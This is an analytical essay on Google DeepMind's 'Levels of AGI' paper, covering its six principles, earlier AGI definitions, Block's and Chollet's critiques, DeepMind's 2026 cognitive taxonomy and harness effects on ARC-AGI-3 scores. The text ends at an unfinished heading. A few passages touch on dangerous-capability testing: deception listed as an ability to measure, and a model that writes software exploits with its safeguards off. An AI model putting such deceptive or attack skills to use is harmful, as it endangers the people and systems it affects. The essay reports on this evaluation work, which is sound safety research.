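# The six principles for defining AGI in Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper

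## Where the six principles came from and what they say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It contrasts with narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, forecasters argue about when it will arrive, and some researchers treat it as the point where extreme risks begin, but they often mean different things by the term. Someone who thinks AGI requires only breadth can say it arrived in 2023, while someone who expects it to outperform people at most paid work has a much more capable system in mind.

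In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, posted a proposal for defining AGI, usually known as the "Levels of AGI" paper. Its conference version, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), sets out six principles for a definition of AGI and uses them to build a scale for grading AI systems. Meredith Ringel Morris, the first author, directed DeepMind's research on how people interact with AI. The other seven were Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, Allan Dafoe, Clement Farabet, Aleksandra Faust, Noah Fiedel, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and Tris Warkentin. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the work in 2024 as a position paper, a kind of paper in which researchers argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment.

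The group of eight wanted a shared vocabulary. In *Levels of AGI*, a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Morris (2024) guessed that 100 experts asked to define AGI would give 100 related but different answers. The group argues that agreed terms would help researchers compare models and describe a system's progress toward AGI, help developers match safety measures to risks, and help regulators write clear criteria.

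### Nine earlier definitions

Morris and colleagues noted the strengths and faults of nine definitions of AGI that they considered prominent, and based their six principles on those observations.

Two of the nine definitions, Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game and the philosopher John Searle's 1980 account of "strong AI", are older than the term AGI. The group traces the term to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on future weapons and arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel spread the term among computer scientists from 2001, and Murray Shanahan defined it in his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*. OpenAI included its own definition in its 2018 charter.

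The last three came out of public arguments about how close AGI was. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Musk a bet on whether AGI would exist by 2029, and he had to define AGI to make the bet workable. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman proposed replacing Turing's test with a commercial one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, one of them a Google vice president, argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT already had the essential property of AGI.

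| Definition | What it requires | What Morris and colleagues kept or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A person exchanging text with a machine cannot tell it from a human. | Kept Turing's preference for asking what a machine can do over whether it thinks. Rejected the test, which often shows how easy people are to fool. |
| Searle, 1980 | The machine has a mind and literally understands. | Rejected as impractical, since scientists do not agree on how to detect consciousness in a machine. |
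| Gubrud, 1997 | The system rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. | Kept the part about abilities. Rejected the comparison with the brain, because today's language models succeed without learning as humans do. |
| Legg and Goertzel, 2001 | The machine can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. | Kept the limit to non-physical tasks. Found it unclear which tasks and which people count. |
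| Shanahan, 2015 | The system is not specialised and can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. | Kept the ability to learn as a requirement. |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work. | Kept the indifference to inner mechanism. Objected that economic value may miss artistic or emotional skill, and that realising it takes deployment. |
| Marcus, 2022 | The intelligence is flexible and general, and about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Five test tasks go with it. | Kept the pairing of breadth with reliability, and the stress on flexibility. Found the five tasks too few, and noted that one of them, cooking in any kitchen, needs a robot body. |
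| Suleyman, 2023 | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million within months. | Kept the idea of complex real-world tasks that people value. Rejected profit as the target, as too narrow and possibly dangerous. |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | The system covers a wide range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, and can pick up new tasks from instructions. | Kept generality. Rejected generality without a standard of performance. |

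Some of these verdicts look different when compared with the original texts. Morris and colleagues classify Gubrud's definition as an analogy to the brain, and they quote only the sentence that mentions the brain's complexity and speed. In the next sentence of *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud adds that such systems need not be modelled on the brain and need not be "conscious". Gubrud cared whether they could replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. His definition, the earliest on the list to use the term "artificial general intelligence", was therefore already close to the DeepMind group's first principle, and the group could have cited it as further support.

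DeepMind's disagreement with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig is also narrower than the table suggests. It is mainly over how reliable a system with broad abilities has to be before it counts as AGI. The two did have a standard of performance. They wrote that the best models were competent at nearly any information task that humans can do, that someone can pose in ordinary language, and that has a measurable result. The standard was forgiving. They admitted that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, and they thought that removing every such flaw would amount to building a superintelligence. They also wanted a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a yes-or-no verdict, which is close to what DeepMind built.

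Two of the other proposals were made for a different purpose from the one Morris and colleagues judge them by. Suleyman said outright that his test was only about whether a machine can make a meaningful impact in the world, not whether it is intelligent as such, and he coined a separate term, "artificial capable intelligence", for systems that can. Morris and colleagues allow for this by describing some of their nine as "AGI-adjacent". Marcus proposed his five tasks as terms for a bet. Musk would win if AI managed any three of them by 2029, and Marcus later made explicit that a single system had to do all three. Such a rule can settle a bet without being a complete test of general intelligence, and Marcus did not present it as one.

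OpenAI's definition has the most institutional weight because it is part of the company's mission. The company's chief executive later restated that mission in *Our principles*, writing that AGI should benefit all of humanity but not explaining what would count as AGI (Altman, 2026).

### The six principles

From the nine cases Morris and colleagues arrived at these criteria, given here in their order and in plain words:

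1. **Capabilities, not processes.** Judge a system by what it can accomplish, whatever goes on inside it.
2. **Generality and performance.** Ask both how wide a range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them.
3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.** Require non-physical abilities, among them the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, but do not require a body.
4. **Potential, not deployment.** Count what a system has shown it can do in tests, even if nobody has put it to use in the open world.
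5. **Ecological validity.** Test systems on tasks that resemble real ones and that people value, for economic or other reasons.
6. **The path to AGI, not a single endpoint.** Describe progress in stages instead of drawing one finishing line.

Morris and colleagues say that "any definition of AGI" should meet all six principles. Nine examples are weak support for such a broad claim, especially since they chose the examples themselves and gave no rule for the choice. The examples were also not all independent of the people judging them. One is partly the work of Legg, a co-author of the paper, and Marcus reports that Legg was happy with another.

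The survey supports some principles much more than others. A majority of the definitions support the first principle and the decision to leave out physical tasks. The group also says that all nine emphasise generality to some degree, though this is a generous reading of Searle, whose strong AI is about having a mind rather than many skills. Other principles draw on only one or two definitions. The requirement that a system can learn comes from Shanahan and Marcus. The fourth principle answers a fault that the group found in OpenAI's definition, and the fifth builds on what they liked in Suleyman's test. The sixth draws little from the nine definitions and is modelled on the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from no automation to cars that drive themselves. The survey therefore mostly illustrates the principles, and each one needs its own argument.

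The paper makes a milder claim elsewhere. In the abstract, the six principles are conditions for a "useful" classification, and in the conclusion, they are conditions for a clear and "operationalizable" definition, meaning one that people can turn into measurements. This milder reading seems better. On this reading, Searle's idea of a machine with a mind isn't a mistake about AGI, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide from test results whether a particular system qualifies.

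### The levels, and which principles shape them

Morris and colleagues built their scale as a grid. Its rows grade performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. Its two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
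|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None yet |
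| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes | None yet; the name for this cell is artificial superintelligence |

Levels 2 to 4 compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level when it reaches the threshold on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. "Levels of AGI" placed the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1 overall because it judged them Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

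Morris and colleagues also use the grid to classify rival definitions of AGI. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1. The definitions from Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman fit best at Level 2, and OpenAI's at Level 4.

This table exists in more than one version. The group published the paper in November 2023 and revised it in January 2024 and June 2024. The June revision was for ICML and has the word "Position" in its title. In a further revision in September 2025, the group renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept its threshold at the 99th percentile. They did not update the ratings, which still date from September 2023, so the "not yet achieved" entries are judgements only about the systems of that time.

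By the group's own account, only two of the six principles determine the shape of the grid. Principle 2 supplies its two dimensions, and Principle 6 is the reason it has several rows. The other four (1, 3, 4 and 5) concern what evidence should place a system in a particular cell. For example, a laboratory testing whether its new model is a Competent AGI would look for median skilled performance across most cognitive tasks. Under these four principles, it would score the model's results regardless of how the model reached them, include tests of learning and self-knowledge, accept results from before release, and choose tasks that people care about outside the laboratory.

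The split is imperfect because Principle 3, which is on the measurement side, also appears in the heading of the general column, where the group defines generality in terms of non-physical tasks and learning new skills. A critic who thinks general intelligence needs a body would have to redefine that column as well as change the test.

A larger gap is that Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks should make up the general column, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some should be compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but probably short of 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They also called their placement of systems in the grid approximate. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in May 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which calls the levels a first step, says that work on AGI still lacks empirical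 grounding, and proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

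## Judging what a system can do, and which abilities count

"Levels of AGI" does not provide a test, and writing one first requires deciding what counts as evidence. Principle 1 limits the evidence to what a system accomplishes, and Principle 3 specifies which accomplishments matter.

### The argument for ignoring mechanism

The first principle rests on three premises from Morris and colleagues' discussion of Turing and Searle. A machine's abilities are much easier to measure than whether it thinks. They also matter more for the machine's effects. A firm that wants to automate its bookkeeping needs to know how often the accounts come out right, and learning that the software "understands" them would add little. Finally, nobody can yet test a machine for consciousness, which is why the group rejected Searle's definition.

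On this view, a system could be an AGI without thinking or understanding as people do, and without consciousness or feelings. The group still considers these qualities possible research topics.

The premise about consciousness is narrower than the other two. Researchers can investigate some facts about process, such as whether a program worked out an answer or retrieved it from its training data. The group acknowledges in a footnote that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, may one day provide measures of process that future definitions of AGI could use. Such measures still look distant, since Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully understanding neural networks to research likely to help safety work within 18 months.

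The premise about effects is more open to criticism. A system's effects depend partly on what it does in situations that nobody tested, and knowing how it works can help predict that. Two students may both get full marks, one by understanding the subject and the other by memorising last year's answers, and the difference will show in the next exam.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block considered an extreme version of the memorising student in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the view that behaviour alone settles whether something is intelligent. He began with the best version of that view, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

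Block then described a machine that has this capacity. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. A huge team of programmers goes through them and stores in the machine every string that reads as a conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this after each new remark until the hour is up, choosing only from conversations that match the whole exchange so far. Its replies are always sensible, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

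Block thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because they processed information quite differently from us, if they could trade with us and write for our journals. But he objected to calling a system intelligent when it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. For example, a person could seem to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, but nobody who knew the trick would credit that person with the moves.

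No one could build the full machine. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^300 strings of 100 words, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if only a minute fraction of the strings made sense, there would be nowhere to store them. But one imaginable case is enough for Block's argument that the capacity to reply sensibly is different from thought.

Morris and colleagues can accept that conclusion because they don't define AGI in terms of thought or reason. If somebody built Block's machine and extended it to every cognitive task, it would be an AGI under Principle 1. Many people will find that absurd, but the machine would take over much the same work as a system that really thought. It would also pose many of the same problems for regulators, who are among the people the definition is meant to serve.

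Partial versions of Block's lookup machine are a more practical worry. A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well by retrieving the answers. "Levels of AGI" proposes a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, and a system has to pass the new tasks as well as the old ones. A partial lookup table fails on the new tasks. Block's complete table would pass them, because its programmers foresaw every remark. The living benchmark therefore works only against lookup machines that someone could build, which is enough for a tester.

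### Skill that training data can buy

Adding new questions doesn't fully answer an objection from François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. His example is a lookup table slightly more flexible than Block's. It matches each new situation to the most similar one in memory and repeats the action stored there. Given enough examples, such a table can master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it will still have almost no ability to handle anything different.

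Chollet thought the deep learning systems of his day worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

When we meet a strong human chess player, we can reasonably infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and a person needs general ability to learn it. Chollet's point is that the inference fails for a machine, which may have acquired the skill in another way. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

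generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, experience is what it learns from, and generalisation difficulty reflects how far the task departs from what that experience prepared it for. If two systems reach the same skill but one needed a thousand times as much practice, that one scores much lower.

Whether this conflicts with Principle 1 depends on what "process" means. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that Chollet's definition moves the focus from outcomes to processes, meaning how efficiently a system trains. But a tester can measure that efficiency without looking inside the system, by giving it a fixed amount of instruction in an unfamiliar skill and recording how well it then does. The tester does need to know the system's training history, because a skill that looks new may have been in the training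 data.

Morris and colleagues cite Chollet and accept part of his argument. They call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use. But they treat learning as one tested ability among many, while Chollet equates it with intelligence. He would give a low rating to a system that has expert skill at thousands of tasks, all acquired from data, but learns new tasks very slowly. It is unclear how the DeepMind group would rate it. Principle 3 makes learning a prerequisite for AGI, which implies that learning tasks must be compulsory, but the group did not decide whether any tasks should be.

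*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, contains the more moderate view that intelligence probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, but that efficient learning is a sign of it. That view seems right for a definition of AGI. Chollet grants that skill at a task is the proper measure when people only want the system to do that task. For example, someone who needs a tax return done has no reason to care how the software learned to do it, at least until the tax rules change and the software has to adapt.

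Chollet had also argued that adding data about a task can raise skill without improving generalisation at all. Recent evidence complicates this claim. For *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers trained models on chess, web text or molecules written as strings of characters, while withholding the training signal for one skill. They then restored the signal at different stages and measured how much more training the models needed to reach a fixed standard. Once a model's general training had passed a certain point, it needed only 24% to 38% as much as a model starting from scratch, depending on the domain, and further general progress sharply reduced that amount. These results suggest that broader data can also speed up learning. They don't refute Chollet's claim, because the withheld skill came from the same domain as the rest of the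 training. The chess models, for instance, had already learned something about judging the king's safety before the signal for that skill returned.

### Why a body is optional

The 2024 conference version added the words "but not Physical" to the heading of Principle 3, but the text under the earlier heading already said that physical skill adds to a system's generality without being a condition for AGI. This position follows most of the earlier definitions, and "Levels of AGI" also notes that robotics seemed to lag behind the rest of AI.

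The lag in robotics is a poor reason for leaving out physical tasks. By the same logic, the group could have left out mathematics, since they judged the chatbots of 2023 to be weak at it. The reason also stops applying as robots improve, and they have improved since 2023. A better argument starts from how we judge people. Block observes that a paralysed person keeps the capacity to respond intelligently even when they can't exercise it. If a person who cannot move can have general intelligence, it is odd to require a machine to have working hands.

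Advocates of embodied AI, who think that intelligence depends on having a body, can reply that even someone who has never walked has usually felt weight, warmth and pressure. They argue that we come to understand ideas such as "heavy" or "slippery" by dealing with physical things, and that a system that has only read about the world may lack this understanding. Morris and colleagues concede that a body may be necessary for acquiring the knowledge behind some cognitive tasks, or at least be one way to acquire it, and so could be critical on some routes to AGI.

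That concession is compatible with a definition that excludes physical tasks. Suppose a test asks which of several knots will slip under load. If only systems with hands can learn to answer well, systems without hands will get the question wrong, and the test needs no separate rule about bodies. A robot's years of tying knots are part of how it reached its answer, and under Principle 1 only the answer counts. Most of the case for embodiment is therefore a prediction about which systems will pass. It becomes an objection to the definition if someone holds that tying the knot is itself part of general intelligence, as Marcus's cooking task implies. "Levels of AGI" does not refute this view and describes the question as a matter of debate.

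### Turning self-knowledge into tasks

Principle 3 requires metacognition but not physical ability. Psychologists use the term for knowing and managing one's own thinking, which sounds like the kind of inner process that testers should ignore under Principle 1.

Morris and colleagues avoid the conflict by describing metacognition in terms of what a system can do. Besides learning new skills, the system should know when to ask for help, which requires some awareness of its limits. A tester can check this awareness by asking the system to estimate its performance before or after a task and comparing the estimate with the result. Morris and colleagues also include theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, though they note that some psychologists classify it separately. They include these abilities partly because a system that can't recognise its limits or model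 its user is harder to keep in line with what people want.

A hypothetical case shows why a system's ability to flag its own likely errors deserves a separate test. Systems A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. A presents all its answers with the same confidence. B marks 35 of its answers as doubtful, and 28 of those are wrong, so only 2 of its 30 errors go unmarked. Suppose a user has time to check and correct 35 answers. With B, the user checks the marked answers and ends up with 98 correct. With A, the user has to choose at random, finds 10 or 11 errors on average, and ends up with about 80 correct. B is far more useful despite having the same accuracy, and a tester can establish this without knowing how B decides what to mark.

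B might be using a crude rule, such as marking every long question. Principle 1 allows this as long as the rule keeps working. A new set of questions in which the long ones are easy would show whether B relies on such a rule. The scoring also has to penalise needless warnings, because a system that marked all 100 answers would catch every error without being useful.

### DeepMind's taxonomy of 2026

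The levels paper named a few abilities to test and left the rest open. Ryan Burnell and twelve co-authors, including Morris, Dafoe and Legg, filled in the list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, first released in March 2026. Drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, they divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others.

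| Faculty | What it is for | Some of the abilities listed under it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from the senses or from text | Recognising objects, following speech, reading |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Writing, speaking, operating a computer, motor control |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Staying on task, ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Forming concepts, learning by watching, learning languages |
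| Memory | Keeping track of information over time | World knowledge, recall of events, discarding outdated facts |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, analogy, arithmetic |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Calibrating confidence, noticing errors, choosing how to learn |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning, suppressing habits, switching between tasks |
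| Problem solving | Overcoming obstacles | Mathematics, intuitive physics, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition | Handling social situations | Theory of mind, negotiation, deception |

Burnell and colleagues state a policy consistent with Principle 1, that their taxonomy covers what a system accomplishes and takes no position on the mechanism. Some of the entries are harder to reconcile with that policy. They say that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning, which is a condition on how a system reaches its answer. They list "thought generation" as an ability while admitting that internal thoughts may be impossible to evaluate. They also worry that a system with internet access could pass a history test by searching instead of using its memory, which the test is meant to measure. Under a strict reading of Principle 1, how the system reached a right answer would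 not matter. But they want to diagnose a system's weaknesses as well as grade its results, and that requires some attention to process.

The taxonomy also blurs Principle 3's distinction between cognitive and physical tasks. It lists motor control, the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, under generation. According to a footnote, a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but the taxonomy makes no similar exception for motor control. Burnell and colleagues leave open how testers should combine the abilities into a score for the whole faculty, and that choice determines how much the lack of a body would lower a chatbot's score.

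Their procedure for testing has three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad suite of tasks, with tasks aimed at each faculty.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. Work out what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty, and plot the ten results as a "cognitive profile".

The tasks should ideally be held out, meaning the questions stay private so developers cannot train on them. They should also vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Keeping questions private works well against memorised answers but less well against Chollet's objection, because a developer who knows from the published taxonomy that analogies will be tested can still train a model on millions of other analogies.

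For the human baseline, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. "Levels of AGI" instead compares a system with people who already have the relevant skill. The broader sample suits a study of general faculties such as attention, which have no obvious class of experts.

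The paper's three example profiles are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues had not measured any real system this way. One imaginary system falls below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties, another beats the median in all ten, and the third outperforms everyone sampled in every faculty. They argue that a system that trails people in any one faculty clearly lacks human generality, but that even scores at the 99th percentile in all ten would call for further scrutiny, because no sample captures the full range of human ability. They describe their choice of these ten faculties as a hypothesis.

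The procedure depends on tests that mostly did not exist when *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* came out. Alongside the paper, DeepMind announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where it saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The first two are the abilities that Principle 3 names as prerequisites for AGI.

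## Judging ability before deployment, on tasks people value

A laboratory could run every test in DeepMind's taxonomy on a system that it never releases. Under Principle 4, the results would still count.

### Why use is not part of the definition

Whether people use a system depends on more than its ability. Suppose a program reads X-rays better than nearly all radiologists. One country licenses it, while another bans it because its law requires a doctor to read every scan. The program is equally good in both countries, but under a definition that required use, it would pass only in the first. Ethical objections, safety concerns and public distrust can also keep a capable system out of use.

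Morris and colleagues apply this principle to labour. The number of workers a system has replaced depends on what employers and governments have done with it, so nobody can know that number before deployment. Testers can try to find out in advance whether the system is capable of replacing workers, because that depends on the system itself.

Testing in advance matters most for dangerous abilities. If a system had to be in use before it counted as an AGI, a regulator could not set conditions for releasing one. The DeepMind group leans towards including skills such as deception and advanced biochemistry in AGI tests, and under Principle 4, testers can study these skills in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The group admits that publishing such tests could help malicious people train systems in those skills.

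OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model the company released in September 2026, reports that with its safeguards off, the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The released version refuses to write such attacks, so someone who looked only at public use would badly underestimate what the model can do.

OpenAI's charter is ambiguous about deployment, so it less clearly makes the mistake that Principle 4 is meant to correct. Morris and colleagues object that its standard, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, implies deployment, because the value appears only when someone puts the system to work. But "economically valuable" describes the work, and a tester can give a system and a professional the same assignment and see which does it better. OpenAI now runs such comparisons in a test called GDPval, which the OpenAI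 researcher Tejal Patwardhan described in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) as a key way to measure progress towards AGI. Principle 4 resolves the charter's ambiguity in favor of ability, and the DeepMind group reads the charter that way when it places the definition at Level 4 of its own scale.

Under this principle, a model that a company kept for internal use would also count as an AGI as soon as the company's own tests showed that it met the standard. The public would have only the company's word for that, or might hear nothing at all. Morris and colleagues don't specify who has to see the test results, and they rated only public systems. Principle 4 is of little use to a regulator unless independent testers can examine models before release.

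### Whether a threshold of ability changes anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate ability from use, but they conclude that reaching AGI would matter much less than people expect. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that AI changes an economy only as people adopt it. Adoption requires finished products, trained staff, reorganised firms and suitable laws, and it took decades for electricity and computing. A company's announcement that it had built an AGI would therefore give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

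Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can establish in advance that a system could replace workers. They call it a "category error" to test a system alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, and they think society should not. They conclude that people can meaningfully judge that a system was an AGI only in retrospect.

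The medical example is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who loses the right to run trials can still design them, and a tester can compare a system's trial designs with a researcher's without involving patients. But the two writers who use the example also argue that testers can't realistically simulate the messy conditions of real work. If that is right, laboratory results will overstate what a system could do in a job, even if the definition carefully separates potential from deployment.

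Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about effects holds better for economic growth than for some dangers. A single group with a system that can break into computers could do serious damage without waiting for firms to reorganise. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety policy and strengthened its protections against misuse, so in this case a threshold of ability did lead to action. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI needed only a definition of one dangerous skill, not a definition of AGI. They make a similar point about AI that improves itself. They want early warning of it, but note that an AGI might be far from having that ability and that a system might have it without being an AGI.

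### Realistic tasks and valued tasks

If ability is judged by tests before deployment, the choice of tasks matters a great deal. Principle 5 calls for realistic tasks that people value, and Morris and colleagues count social and artistic value as well as economic value. They accept that using such tasks may mean giving up measures that are easy to automate. They expect open-ended and interactive tasks to be more realistic, though harder to score.

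*Levels of AGI* calls this "ecological validity", a term from psychology, where researchers dispute its meaning. Egon Brunswik introduced it for how reliably a cue, such as an object's apparent size, indicates a fact about the surroundings, such as the object's distance. Many psychologists now use it for how well an experiment reflects real life. *The "Real-World Approach" and Its Problems* (2020) argues that this use is too vague, and that researchers should specify which situations they want their results to apply to. That is good advice for AGI tests too, because "realistic legal work" could mean drafting a will from tidy notes or calming a client who has brought the wrong documents.

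The principle requires a test to be realistic and to measure something people value, and a test can meet one requirement without the other. Filling in a form that nobody will read is a realistic office task, but hardly anyone values it. People highly value comforting a grieving friend, but a multiple-choice quiz about it would be unrealistic. Observing people at work can show that a task is realistic, but deciding that it is valuable requires a judgement about what matters.

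Realism also affects the choice of human baseline. In an example from "Levels of AGI," comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. The paper leaves open whether people in an AGI test should have tools, including AI tools, and suggests that the answer may vary by task.

Requiring tasks that people value raises the question of who decides which tasks those are. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI rests on views about what is worth building and for whom, and that researchers often present these views as technical choices. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), a later position paper by Blili-Hamelin and a larger group, lists this presumption of neutrality among the traps of making AGI the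 field's goal.

In their 2024 critique, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that "Levels of AGI" sets out to provide a neutral common language but then rejects economic value as the only standard, which is a judgement about what matters. That judgement also makes AGI harder to measure, although the DeepMind group wanted a measurable definition. The critics call the exclusion of physical tasks "unexplained" and see it as ranking the mental above the physical. "Unexplained" is too strong, since the DeepMind group gave reasons, if weak ones.

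The point about economic value is correct, but it doesn't refute Principle 5. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think nobody can avoid such judgements and researchers should make them openly, and Morris and colleagues do say openly that they want tasks people value. Morris and colleagues offer less guidance for when people disagree about which tasks are valuable. They call for a way to agree on new tasks, with input from many organisations and academic disciplines, but that could still leave out the nurses, carers and musicians whose work the tasks represent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want a more democratic process.

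The choice of tasks can change how a system is rated. Suppose a system meets the standard on 90% of office tasks and 40% of caring tasks. It passes 65% of the test overall if the two kinds count equally, but the same system passes 85% if office work makes up nine-tenths of the test.

### Ability in ideal conditions and in ordinary hands

Principles 4 and 5 are in tension when a system performs much better for expert users than for ordinary ones. Morris and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes images from written descriptions. They rate it "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, although their scale calls for a comparison with skilled adults. They add that in practice it may be only "Competent", because most users struggle to write instructions that produce its best images. As evidence, they cite user studies and online markets where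 skilled users sell such instructions. They conclude that tests should approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance".

A company could test an image generator before release by inviting ordinary people to use the planned interface and having judges rate the pictures. Principle 4 would allow the early test, and Principle 5 would govern its conditions. But the two principles don't determine whether the program's level should be based on the results experts get with it or the results ordinary users get. It would be sensible to report both levels and say which group each one applies to.

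A larger gap appeared in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from the organisation that runs the test, gives the model two very different scores. They come from two harnesses, meaning the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves:

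- With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes that it chose to keep. Its best score was 62.7%.
- With a harness that used OpenAI's own features, Astra's hidden reasoning carried over from one request to the next, and the software condensed long histories. Its best score was 99.9%.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% with the first harness and 98.0% with the second.

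The higher score is the better evidence of Astra's potential. Letting the model keep its reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the people it was compared with could also remember their thinking from a move earlier. The more generous set-up is also closer to normal use, so ideal and ordinary conditions don't conflict here as they usually do. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published two months before, that its products already use both settings. They raised the score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

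ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness, since a common set-up makes models from different companies easier to compare. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Choosing what to write down is a useful skill, but a model can lack it and still be able to learn the games.

If a harness gives a model enough help, the score no longer measures the model alone. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had no such tools. Burnell and colleagues' rule that people and systems should have the same tools would also exclude comparing these results with the human players' scores.

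These results make low scores hard to interpret under Principle 4. A system that scores high in fair conditions has the ability being tested, but a low score may only mean that the tester chose a poor set-up. Any conclusion that a system falls short of AGI is therefore provisional until testers have tried other reasonable set-ups.

ARC-AGI-3 also shows a conflict between Principles 3 and 5. Its games are a good test of learning because they are unfamiliar, but this also makes them nothing like the tasks people value. A complete AGI test would probably need some artificial tasks like these alongside realistic ones.

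### Two tests built on paid work

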